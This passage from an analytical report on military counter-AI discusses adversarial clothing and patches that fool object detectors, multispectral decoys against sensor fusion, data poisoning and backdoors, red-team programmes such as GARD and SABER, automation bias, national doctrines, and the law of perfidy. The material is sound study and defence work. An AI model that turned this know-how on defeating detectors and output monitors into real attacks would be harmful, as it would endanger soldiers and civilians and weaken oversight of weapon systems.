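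LGS and NAPGuard both failed against a larger pattern. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern designed to fool several defended detectors at once. Two people wore them and turned in circles in front of a camera. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96 percent of frames, and from each of nine defended detectors in more than 64 percent. One of the nine had undergone adversarial training, but only against small changes to every pixel. Large patterns are a particular problem for software that removes patches, because removing a pattern that covers a whole person or vehicle also removes the person or vehicle.

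A detector could instead decline to label anything too unlike its training data. Its confidence score is a poor measure of how familiar an object is. In the earlier example, a familiar tank and an unfamiliar object both got 98 percent for "tank", although their highest raw scores were 10 and 2. A check on the raw scores would have flagged the unfamiliar object. But an attacker who knows about the check can calculate a pattern that both changes the label and raises the raw score. The National Academies describe separate monitoring software that takes over when a system's output goes outside preset limits. Such a monitor could reject a tank moving at 200 km/h, but not a plausible decoy.

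A system that declines to judge unfamiliar objects also creates work for people. Suppose it examines 1,000 objects, 50 of them unfamiliar, and flags 90 percent of the unfamiliar ones and 5 percent of the rest. It passes about 93 objects to a person, about half of them needlessly. A strike drone without a radio link can't refer the decision to a person, so if strange paint on a truck makes it decline to attack, the paint has protected the truck.

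### Sensor fusion

Combining sensors should force an enemy to fool several at once. Suppose a camera, a thermal camera and a radar each miss 20 percent of targets. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 percent of targets (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) escape all three. If every miss has the same cause, such as a bridge hiding the vehicles, all three miss the same 20 percent and the extra sensors catch no more targets.

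Even a rare shared cause of failure makes it much more likely that all three sensors will miss the same target. Suppose each sensor misses 20 percent of targets, including 5 percent that are invisible to all three, and the other misses are independent. All three sensors will then miss 5.4 percent of targets, nearly seven times the 0.8 percent expected if all misses were independent. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this difference. Multispectral camouflage creates such a shared cause because it works against several kinds of sensor.

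Multispectral decoys can also cause false alarms in several sensors at once. An inflatable launcher with a heat source and a metal reflector imitates a real launcher's shape, temperature and radar echo. The effect depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. In the table, each sensor misses 20 percent of real targets and wrongly accepts 10 percent of harmless objects, and all errors are independent.

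| Sensors that must agree | Real targets missed | Harmless objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If all three sensors must agree before the system reports a target, ordinary objects almost never cause a false alarm, but a good multispectral decoy may pass every time, and an enemy can hide a real launcher by fooling only one sensor. If a detection by any one sensor is enough, hiding becomes very hard, but a decoy needs only one convincing signature.

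Researchers have shown both problems in self-driving cars. In 2021 Yulong Cao and colleagues calculated a shape for a 3D-printed object that the software failed to detect from either camera or lidar data. In 2024 Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues fooled six systems that combined cameras and lidar by attacking only the camera, because its false data outweighed the correct lidar data. In both studies the attackers knew the models, but an army usually wouldn't know its enemy's models.

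The Pentagon's zero-trust strategy requires every user, device and program to keep proving its identity. The National Academies recommended extending it to all the Air Force's AI systems and argued that it would cover most of the places where an enemy could attack them. Zero trust should make it harder to insert false images into a data link, but it doesn't protect against decoys such as inflatable tanks, because the camera and the image are both authentic.

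### Repainting and retraining

Retraining can restore a detector's performance once its developers know about a deception. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after training on vehicles with reflectors. TNO's artificial images suggest that developers can start retraining before they have many real examples.

The outcome then depends on how quickly each side adapts. Suppose an enemy repaints its trucks in a new pattern every *R* days, and the drones get an updated model *U* days after each pattern appears. If every new pattern fools the drones until the update arrives, the trucks are protected for a fraction *U*/*R* of the time, or all of the time if *U* is at least *R*.

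| Days between repaints | Days to update | Share of time protected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 7 | 10 | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 29% |

Developers can update thousands of drones by copying one file to them, while the enemy has to paint every truck with a new pattern. But the developers first have to notice that pattern. A model that has learned many patterns may also resist the next one better.

Testing takes up part of the update time, but skipping it is risky. In the ARMOR experiments, the stage with blacked-out backgrounds raised the detector's average confidence against calculated patches from 0.25 to 0.59. It also lowered average precision on ordinary images from 1.00 to 0.64, because the detector raised many false alarms. A developer who tested the update only against the patches would have missed this problem and released the detector with it.

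The National Academies recommend keeping training data on separate networks from operational systems for security, but acknowledge that this conflicts with updating models in near real time. Retraining on battlefield data also gives the enemy a chance to influence the next model.

### Red teams

A red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat a system before the real enemy does. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) aimed to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack, because existing ones stopped only particular attacks. It left behind a virtual test bed called Armory, a set of photographs of physical patches, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models, according to DARPA's *GARD*. In March 2024 a DARPA official said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the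 Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). IBM has since produced a version of the toolbox for military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. These tools make weaknesses easier to measure, but the success of adversarial clothes against nine defences in 2025 suggests that a broad defence is still missing.

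GARD's successor in this area, SABER, tests whole vehicles. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could inspect the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) says the Pentagon lacked the test ground, tools, procedures for combining attacks, and rules for certifying red teams that a realistic exercise needs. Nathaniel Bastian, then the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

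In SABER's first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across rough terrain while the red team tries to slow it down with physical objects, calculated attacks, electronic warfare and hacking. In the second, a drone attempts reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise includes four experiments over nine months, so that the red team can improve. Bastian scores the team's effectiveness as

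*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

Here *P* is the share of its normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows a vehicle from 20 km/h to 5, so *P* is 0.25. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5, the score is 2.4. A quick, cheap attack with *T* and *C* of 0.1 that slows the vehicle only to 15 km/h scores 3.2. The formula gives higher scores to attacks that an enemy could easily repeat, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean the vehicle is in much danger.

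A realistic exercise should also limit the red team to what an enemy could know. It should compare calculated patterns with plain nets or patches of the same size, because otherwise testers can't tell whether the calculation was worth the effort. The vehicle's usual operators should take part without knowing which runs include an attack.

SABER is still at an early stage. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. No exercise results appear to be public yet. DARPA describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" on its programme page, *SABER*.

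### Human review

A person can easily catch errors that only software makes. Nobody who looked at the 3D-printed turtle that software classified as a rifle would make the same mistake. But human review works only if the reviewer examines the picture and not just the software's label and score. It also helps much less against a decoy built to fool people, especially in poor video.

Human reviewers catch fewer decoys when they are rushed. In the earlier example with 20 launchers and 80 decoys, the software raised 58 alarms, 40 of them for decoys. A careful reviewer who rejects 90 percent of those decoys and keeps every launcher passes on 22 targets, of which 18 are real. A hurried reviewer who keeps every launcher but rejects only half of the decoys passes on 38 targets, of which 20 are decoys.

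People also trust a machine that is usually right. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the computer failed to report a problem, students using it missed the problem more often than those without it. Some also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Camouflage exploits the tendency to miss what the computer misses, and decoys exploit the tendency to follow its wrong advice.

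Knowing a little about AI may make this worse. In a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the advice, while those with slightly more tended to trust it too much. Overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore leave operators more confident in a system without making them better at spotting its errors.

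Neither experiment included an enemy trying to cause the machine's errors, and the National Academies found in 2023 that the effect of such attacks on people working with AI was not well understood. The flight experiment probably understates the problem of hidden targets, because its instruments still showed what the computer had missed. In RAND's surveillance scenario, people checked only what the software reported, so even careful checking would not have found a vehicle it missed.

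Reviewers can look for such misses by checking a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. Suppose there are 10,000 such images a day and 20 of them show a hidden launcher. A reviewer who checks 100 a day and recognises every launcher has an 18 percent chance of finding at least one on the first day, and an 86 percent chance within ten days.

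## Counter-AI in military doctrine and organisation

An army needs trained reviewers to check images in which the software found nothing, and a commander to order the check. Defending military AI therefore depends partly on organisation, as does attacking it.

No country has publicly shown that it has everything for counter-AI that armies have for an established specialty such as mine clearance: doctrine (official guidance on how to fight), trained soldiers, equipment, commanders with the authority to order the work, and exercises that include it. China has published a great deal about counter-AI, while Russia and Ukraine have the most practice at deceiving each other's drones.

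### Data, algorithms and computing power

In May 2025, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, described how to defeat an enemy's AI by attacking its data, algorithms and computing power. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* lists the measures proposed against each.

| Target | Measures |
|---|---|
| Data | Feed in junk and corrupted examples; use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another type, or even its engine vibration |
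| Algorithms | Craft inputs that exploit a model's weak spots; disrupt its "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches |
| Computing power | Destroy data centres and links with weapons or hacking ("hard kill"); flood the area with electromagnetic noise that ties up computers ("soft kill") |

Some of these measures are more plausible than others. Changing a vehicle's signature is ordinary camouflage, which lowers a detector's score. Disrupting reward signals would work only against systems that keep learning in the field. These signals are used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a score, and a finished target detector doesn't use them.

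Overloading computers is also harder than it sounds, because a typical detector does about the same amount of calculation for an empty field as for a crowded one. A tracker is more vulnerable because it must match new detections to objects it is already tracking. With 50 of each there are 2,500 possible pairs, and with 500 of each 250,000, although good software rules out most pairs by distance.

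PLA Daily recommended attacking all three targets at once, but the attacks can interfere with each other. Destroying a data centre shuts down the software that the false data was supposed to mislead and alerts the owner that an attack has begun.

Earlier Chinese writing treated the same three targets as things to build. In February 2020, PLA Daily (2020) urged China's forces to gain an advantage in data, computing power and algorithms, and predicted that data would replace people "in the loop". That May, another contributor to PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data were still fragile when fed poisoned data, and that armies should expect their enemies to break into their systems.

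A year later, PLA Daily (2021) emphasised speed, describing decisions based only on a commander's experience as dull and slow. It claimed that the time from observing to acting had shrunk from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By April 2025, according to Defense One, the newspaper was warning that commanders could become too dependent on technology.

The 2020 and 2021 articles appeared on pages set aside for military debate. They show what Chinese officers and researchers discuss, which may differ from what the army's regulations require.

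### The Zhurihe exercise and other Chinese drills

Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a large training ground in northern China, in which the Blue Force seemed to have destroyed the Red Force's artillery. When Blue's guns began moving to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. The Red commander explained that he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had selected the decoys as targets, and Blue had revealed its own positions by firing at them.

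This account is good evidence that Chinese forces practise deception against AI-assisted targeting, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. It gives no date, number of decoys or description of the targeting software, and it doesn't show whether analysts without AI would have made the same mistake. Controllers also decide who counts as killed in an exercise. Half of Red's success didn't depend on AI, because guns reveal their positions whenever they fire, whatever the target.

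Other drills train Chinese forces to see through deception. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to an exercise, so its pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 proposed a framework for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship, but it doesn't show that China has a working weapon of this kind.

Chinese military writers also want commanders to practise overruling their machines. They propose adding deception to simulations and recording when and why officers reject the software's advice. This training could backfire if it only made officers more suspicious. Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time, and officers reject half of its wrong advice but also a fifth of its right advice. If rejecting wrong advice always leads to a correct decision and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, the officers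 are right 77 percent of the time, so they would do better to follow the software. If an enemy's deception reduces the software's accuracy to 50 percent, officers who reject advice at the same rates are right 65 percent of the time, so overruling it helps.

Chinese officers may find it especially hard to decide that an AI system is wrong, because officers with little experience have less to go on. The American think tank FPRI (2025) argues that China uses AI models and wargames to make up for its forces' lack of combat experience. Probasco and colleagues found that the Chinese military also sees decision-support systems as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps.

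Chinese companies openly advertise multispectral camouflage, inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and software that generates test cases to fool AI models, but the advertisements don't show what the army has bought. According to Chinascope's summary, a January 2026 article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, states that AI-enabled electronic warfare is moving from experiments to active use. There is no demonstration of this that outsiders can check.

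In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in the Taiwanese navy's journal, 張 warns that Chinese decision software can fill in missing parts of a picture and so undo Taiwan's efforts to hide its forces. The article recommends polluting the software's data and misleading it with decoys. Software that fills gaps by inference may be unusually vulnerable to these methods, because a few false clues can shape what it infers.

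### American plans for uncrewed deception

In October 2026, the US Army announced several changes that bear on deception. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception was becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. For example, a small ground robot with a heater and a radio transmitter could imitate part of a command post and keep moving. If the enemy destroyed the robot, nobody would die, whereas people running a conventional decoy site have to work close to something they want the enemy to attack.

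The U.S. Army is looking for such methods because, as its new operations guidance, *How the Army Fights* (2026), warns, constant observation makes concealment and surprise increasingly difficult. According to *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (Peck, 2026), the guidance tells the Army to begin by disrupting the enemy's command and control. As armies put more AI into their command systems, disrupting command will increasingly involve counter-AI.

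The Army is also creating organisations and jobs for autonomous warfare. A memo of 1 October orders the vice chief of staff to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). New robotics technicians will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). Someone who knows how a drone's software fails could also advise on how to fool enemy drones, but would need different training and access to intelligence about enemy models.

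American doctrine covers deception but leaves out small units. Turner Shaw, writing in Small Wars Journal, points out that the Army's deception manual, FM 3-13.4, covers only brigades, divisions and theatre commands. Shaw wants squads to set up false observation posts, decoy obstacles and empty heated tents. Martinez, in a US Army staff college paper, cites the same manual as allowing deception at all levels of warfare. Both can be right, because the "tactical level" includes brigades of several thousand soldiers as well as squads of nine.

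That gap matters more now that a cheap drone can hunt a single vehicle. In September 2026, the American task force for drone defence issued a handbook on how to recognise, react to and hide from drones (Nieberg, *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide from*), though hiding is only part of deception.

American exercises already include some suitable opponents. At the National Training Center in California, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy and imitates methods seen in Ukraine. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* argues that battalions could disrupt such an enemy with false signatures, using equipment they already have but don't practise with. *US Air Force debuts 'Reaper' camo to mimic enemy forces* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Air Force introduced a disruptive paint scheme for aircraft that play the enemy, to make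 fighter pilots think more critically. The same aircraft could also test recognition software.

Training at home has not always prepared equipment for war. Colonel Burr Miller, who worked with the American group that assists Ukraine, said that many US systems there "did not survive contact because they were not prepared for the environment" (Defense One, *Lessons from Ukraine are shaping US Army's drones, training, comms*, 2026). He did not say how many of those failures involved AI.

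### Authority and responsibility

The authority an American commander needs depends on the method. Hanging nets or moving decoys inside a unit's own area affects few other people. False radio or navigation signals can disrupt friendly forces and civilian aircraft, so somebody has to coordinate them across a much larger area. Poisoning a foreign supplier's data in peacetime, as Aaron Conti proposes, could cause a diplomatic crisis. American law requires the president's approval for covert action but exempts traditional military activities, so officials could dispute who has the authority to approve such an operation.

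Shaw notes that doctrine has no approved terms for deception by small units and no framework for delegating it. A platoon leader who wants to fake a radio call therefore has little to cite when asking permission.

Responsibility for protecting American AI is spread across several agencies, including ones in the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the Commerce Department. Defense One names four places to start: DARPA's research on deception, the TrojAI search for backdoors, NIST's guidance on AI risk, and the Pentagon test office's rules for continuous testing. None of the agencies behind these efforts commands troops, so none would carry out a counter-AI attack in war. US Cyber Command could attack an enemy's model through a network, but it doesn't handle physical deception, such as painting trucks or running decoy sites. No public document appears to make a single American commander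 responsible for both attacking enemy AI and protecting America's own.

### Russia, Ukraine and other countries

Russia and Ukraine meet the equipment test more clearly than China or the United States because they use their equipment in battle. Russia launches decoy drones with radar lenses and has painted trucks in patterns that may confuse machine vision. Ukraine moves fake Patriot batteries around and sends false navigation signals. Maurin adds that Ukraine makes a long-range decoy drone, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

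Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published a clear doctrine for counter-AI. Russian officers have long studied *maskirovka*, a tradition that combines camouflage, concealment and deception, but it predates machine learning. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in 2024, which shows that a country can create a new military organisation during a war. The fake call at Pokrovsk shows that some Ukrainian deception already happens without a new organisation.

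Among NATO members, public evidence of counter-AI comes mostly from research. The Dutch camouflage study and the German work on calculated patterns came from organisations that do defence research, but neither shows that soldiers train with the results.

An essay in the Australian journal The Forge argues that Australia should specialise in counter-AI because it can't outspend China. It proposes two methods, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", which exploit AI's need for data and for predictable behaviour. The case for a niche is reasonable, but the essay greatly exaggerates the difference in spending. It gives $242 billion as China's spending on AI in 2022, although its own table shows that this was China's entire defence budget. The table's estimate for Chinese military research on AI is $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year, which is still 6 to 32 times the $50 million a year from the Australian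 technology fund that the essay uses for comparison.

### A new specialty or a shared task

*Why the Army Needs Deception Groups*, published by the American think tank CSIS, argues that cheap drones and missiles will target ground forces wherever they fight, so the Army should revive its "ghost armies" as dedicated deception units to support large operations.

The original Ghost Army grew out of dissatisfaction with improvised deception. In Tunisia in 1943, the Americans persuaded German intelligence that an armoured division was 15 miles west of Medjez el Bab when it was about to attack 50 miles to the south. But a few officers had to run such operations with whatever troops they could borrow. According to a wartime account published by the Ghost Army Legacy Project, some observers thought a self-contained unit with its own experts and special equipment could do this better and more widely.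 The Army then formed one, with about 1,100 men, inflatable tanks, sound trucks and radio operators.

A strong argument for leaving the work to existing staffs is that deception depends on intelligence. An article in War on the Rocks explains that deceivers have to work closely with intelligence officers to learn what the enemy already believes. Counter-AI planners also need to know which model the enemy uses and when they retrain it. A separate unit that had to request these facts from an intelligence staff could end up attacking an outdated version of the model.

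Maurin proposes a third arrangement, in which every level from section to corps practises deception as part of one coordinated plan. Without coordination, deceptions can contradict each other. If a platoon pretends to hold a village while its division pretends to have abandoned the area, the enemy may disbelieve both.

The best division of labour probably depends on the method. Nets, heated tents and false radio calls work only if ordinary units use them every day, so they belong in general training. Examining captured models and calculating patterns that might fool them takes scarce skills and computers, but one small team could do it for a whole army. It would need to work closely with the intelligence staff and have units to test its patterns on. The electronic warfare and cyber staffs would keep their own transmitters and hackers, but somebody would have to settle conflicts between staffs,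 for example if an intelligence officer wanted to keep listening to an enemy data link that a jammer was about to block.

### Electronic warfare in the Second World War

Electronic warfare went through a similar change from improvisation to specialty. In June 1940, the British discovered that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets at night. The first British jammers included converted hospital heat-treatment equipment. That same year, the Royal Air Force put a dedicated unit, No. 80 Wing, in charge of jamming.

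The Germans introduced a second beam system and used it to attack Coventry on 14 November 1940. According to the British scientist R. V. Jones, jammers were operating that night but transmitted the wrong tone, which the German receivers filtered out. The British learned the correct tone from equipment recovered from a crashed bomber. By early 1941 they were interfering with a third system. They had to respond to three systems in less than a year, and a small technical error could make a jammer useless.

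Specialist units brought together the people who found enemy signals, those who designed countermeasures and those who used the countermeasures. In late 1943, the British went further and put jamming aircraft and long-range night fighters into one formation, No. 100 Group. A counter-AI team would similarly need to connect the people who examine captured drones with those who issue new camouflage.

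The comparison with radio jamming has limits. Radio operators could often hear whether a signal was still getting through, and bombs that fell in open country showed that the bombers' navigation beams had failed. A drone that ignores a painted truck doesn't show whether the paint worked. Jamming also required trained crews to operate the transmitters, while any soldier can hang a camouflage net.

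Current American plans also emphasise speed. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech* (Vincent, 2026) describes a task force intended to help the United States achieve "adaptation dominance". The Army has also begun updating its drone tactics as soldiers gain experience with new equipment, instead of relying on a process that took years (U.S. Army, *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*). If an enemy changed its recognition model every month, a manual that took three years to write would be 36 models out of date. Counter-AI doctrine should therefore explain how to find and test a weakness, and put current patterns in bulletins that the army can replace quickly.

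Waiting for approval can use up much of the time in which a decoy would work. Suppose an enemy updates its model every 14 days, and a unit needs three days to find a weakness and four to prepare a decoy that exploits it. The decoy is then useful for two days if approval takes five days, or six days if a local commander can approve it in one.

Local approval also has a drawback, because the first use of a trick may teach it to the enemy. The British had radar chaff ready in 1942 but held it back for more than a year, partly because they feared that the Germans would copy it and use it against British radar. The Germans had developed chaff too, and held it back for the same reason. A battalion that used a new decoy to save a few trucks could likewise alert the enemy to a weakness that the battalion's own army had planned to exploit in an offensive.

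## The law of ruses and perfidy

A commander who approves a decoy or a painted pattern must also know whether it is lawful. The law of war allows most deception, but it forbids tricks that exploit the enemy's respect for the law, such as waving a white flag and then opening fire.

### The treaty rules

The main treaty is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I. Article 37 permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so the inflatable launchers in Ukraine and the invented army group of 1944 are both ruses. It also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting him to trust that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that trust.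 The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says examples of perfidy include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status.

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of an online guide for lawyers, lists four conditions for prohibited perfidy. The deception must concern a protection that the law of war provides. It must invite the adversary's confidence in that protection, and the deceiver must intentionally betray that confidence. Finally, the adversary must be killed, injured or, on a broader view, captured as a result, so damage to property is not enough.

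The victim of perfidy need not be the person deceived. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, cites an example from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations. A unit emails the enemy a false offer to surrender, then ambushes the troops who come to accept it. This breaks the rule against perfidy even if none of those troops knew about the email, because the email deceived whoever sent them.

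Article 38's ban on misusing the red cross, the white flag or the United Nations emblem is absolute, so it applies even if nobody gets hurt. A unit that raises a white flag only to delay the enemy breaks this rule but not the ban on killing by perfidy. Article 39 bans the use of neutral states' flags and uniforms. It also bans wearing the enemy's uniform in an attack, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. Forces may use the enemy's passwords, as Price notes, because armies expect to have to guard them.

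The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states, still binds them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law cites the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, in which Rule 57 permits ruses and Rule 65 bans perfidy. The ICRC includes capture in the ban on perfidy, but the United States accepts the ban only for killing and wounding. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, also covers only treacherous killing and wounding. Case Matrix Network, a legal resource on international crimes, records no international case law on this crime.

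### Tanks that read as trees or ambulances

A pattern that makes a program mistake a tank for a tree is camouflage, which the treaty allows by name, and nothing in the text suggests that fooling a program instead of a person changes this. Price says that soldiers may also blend into a city but may not pretend to be civilians. A pattern that makes a program mistake a tank for a farm tractor is therefore closer to perfidy, at least if the crew uses the mistake to get near enough to kill someone.

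The deceiver's intent may depend on how he calculated the pattern. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack* (Kwik, 2024) distinguishes forcing software to give a protected label from only stopping it from recognising a target. An attacker who only lowers the score for "tank" may never learn that the software now labels it a tractor, but one who raises the score for "ambulance" has chosen a protected status, and his program would be good evidence of that choice.

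Suppose a pattern invisible to people makes the enemy's AI label a tank as an ambulance, and the tank then kills enemy soldiers. If an operator called off a strike because of that label, the pattern deceived a person, so there is a strong case for perfidy even on a narrow reading that requires a person to be deceived. If a drone held fire automatically, no person was deceived at the time, so the case depends on whether a machine's mistake counts.

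The ban on misusing emblems may not cover the pattern, because it has no red cross visible to a person. Price suggests expanding the ban to include images meant to make a machine detect an emblem, which implies that it doesn't clearly cover them now. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 15* describes a broad reading of the rule on national emblems, under which the rule also covers electronic symbols shown to a user. By the same reasoning, a pattern that made software draw a red cross on an operator's map might count as misuse, while one that only changed a label inside the drone would not.

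### Whether a machine can be deceived

Price argues that only people can be victims of perfidy, because the treaty refers to an adversary's confidence and beliefs, and computers have no beliefs. The Rome Statute's elements of the crime require the confidence or belief of "one or more persons", as does the American law on military commissions. Price also argues that states would ignore a ban on fooling machines. Almost all of cyberspace is civilian, so malware hidden there nearly always looks civilian, and the ban would rule out most cyber operations.

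Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual disagreed. In a case based on one of their examples, malware posing as a civilian manufacturer's update gets into an official's pacemaker and kills him. The majority considered this perfidy. Price replies that the pacemaker accepted whatever met its programmed conditions, without judging whether anything had legal protection.

Price acknowledges an awkward consequence of this position, which is that the same malware would become perfidy if the official had to approve the update on his phone. Price answers that the rule protects trust between people, not the lives of combatants, whom the enemy may lawfully kill anyway.

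Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei make the best case for the other side in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They imagine a convoy of robot vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian transponder codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical, and its weapons hold fire. The convoy then releases armed drones that kill people. They argue that it is enough that the software relied on the signal in practice, by withholding an otherwise lawful attack.

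They base this on the purpose of the rule, which the British military manual describes as preventing people from abusing legal protection and so weakening it. If fooling machines were lawful, the army whose software took the most care to spare ambulances would be the easiest to exploit. That army would have a reason to make its software less careful, which would put real ambulances at greater risk.

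In 2024, Kwik had preferred the opposite view, that machines can't be fooled because they only execute their programming. But the same article mentions that the two positions can be reconciled by treating the system as an extension of its deployer's will. A commander who fields a drone that spares ambulances has decided in advance to trust the signs of an ambulance. An enemy who betrays that trust betrays human confidence, as Price requires, even if nobody is watching at the time.

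This reading fits the drone much better than the pacemaker, because people programmed the drone to spare ambulances in order to obey the law of war. Price's comparison with passwords also supports it. An army can protect itself by keeping its passwords secret and changing them, but it can't do this with an emblem or a medical convoy's transponder code, which must be public and constant to work.

For weapons that apply the rules of protection themselves, the argument from purpose is therefore the stronger one. Convicting an individual under the Rome Statute would be harder, because a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a commander's trust in advance counts as a person's confidence.

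### Feigned surrender

A false signal might cause a drone's software to classify the soldiers below as surrendering. Feigned surrender is a standard example of perfidy, but the prohibition also depends on what the soldiers do while the drone holds fire. The table is based on the assumption that a machine's mistake counts as an adversary's confidence.

| What the soldiers do next | Does it break the ban on perfidy? |
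|---|---|
| Kill or wound enemy troops | Yes |
| Capture enemy troops | Yes under the Protocol, no in the American view |
| Shoot down the drone | No, because only property is lost |
| Escape | No |

Displaying a white flag to fool the drone would be unlawful in all four cases, because the ban on misusing the flag applies even if there is no victim. A radio signal or a calculated pattern that contains no flag might break neither rule if the soldiers only shot down the drone or got away. Price's article cites the legal scholar Sean Watts for this gap, known as "permissible perfidy". The gap matters more as unmanned weapons replace soldiers, because an ambush that destroys ten drones may not injure anyone. If the drones' owner responded to such tricks by making the drones ignore signs of surrender, they could attack soldiers who really wanted to give up.

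### Strikes on the wrong target

A false pattern that makes an AI system classify a civilian bus as a tank is not perfidy, because it invites the enemy to attack the bus rather than protect it. But the principle of distinction still requires both sides to direct their operations only against military targets. An attacker must also take precautions to limit civilian harm and, under the rule of proportionality, call off a strike if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of constant care to spare civilians applies to all military operations, so it binds the deceiver even if he attacks no one.

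The deceiver also has an attacker's stricter duties only if the deception counts as an attack. Putting a sticker on a bus is not violent, but lawyers increasingly look at the effects of an act as well as the act itself. Kwik compares his own test with the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts.

| What the deceiver intends or foresees | Attacker according to the Oslo Manual | Attacker according to Kwik |
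|---|---|---|
| He directs the weapon at a target he has chosen | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| He wants it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately | Deceiver | Deceiver |
| He only foresees that it will strike indiscriminately | Operator | Deceiver |

Kwik shifts responsibility in the last case because even a careful operator may be unable to spot a calculated pattern before the weapon fires. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, the operator remains the attacker under Kwik's test too.

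Someone who puts the pattern on a bus to get its passengers killed has attacked civilians and may have committed a war crime. If he instead scatters it around a town to waste the enemy's ammunition, he may not care what the weapons hit, but he can foresee that some will hit people. In Kwik's view, he therefore has to weigh that harm before he starts.

A defender who spoofs a weapon usually just wants it to miss. William Boothby, a British expert on weapons law, calls this a "parry". The defender turns the violence away from its intended target without using the weapon as his own, so he doesn't take on an attacker's duties. Kwik gives the historical example of the false reports Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake.

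Drawing a drone off course over farmland is clearly a parry. In one case in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 27*, a defender takes over a missile and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood in the country that launched it, which is clearly not a parry. The hard case is a defender who spoofs every drone above a large city, knowing that some will fall on homes. Boothby would judge this case by what the defender wanted to happen, and Kwik by what the defender could foresee.

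Even if the defender became the attacker, his spoofing could still be lawful, but he would have to take precautions, such as diverting the drones before they reached the city if he could, and judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Foreseeability also matters when someone tampers with training data. Kwik considers ordinary data poisoning less likely to count as an attack, because the poisoner seldom knows when or where the enemy will use the model. A backdoor is more likely to count, because the person who planted it chooses when to show the trigger.

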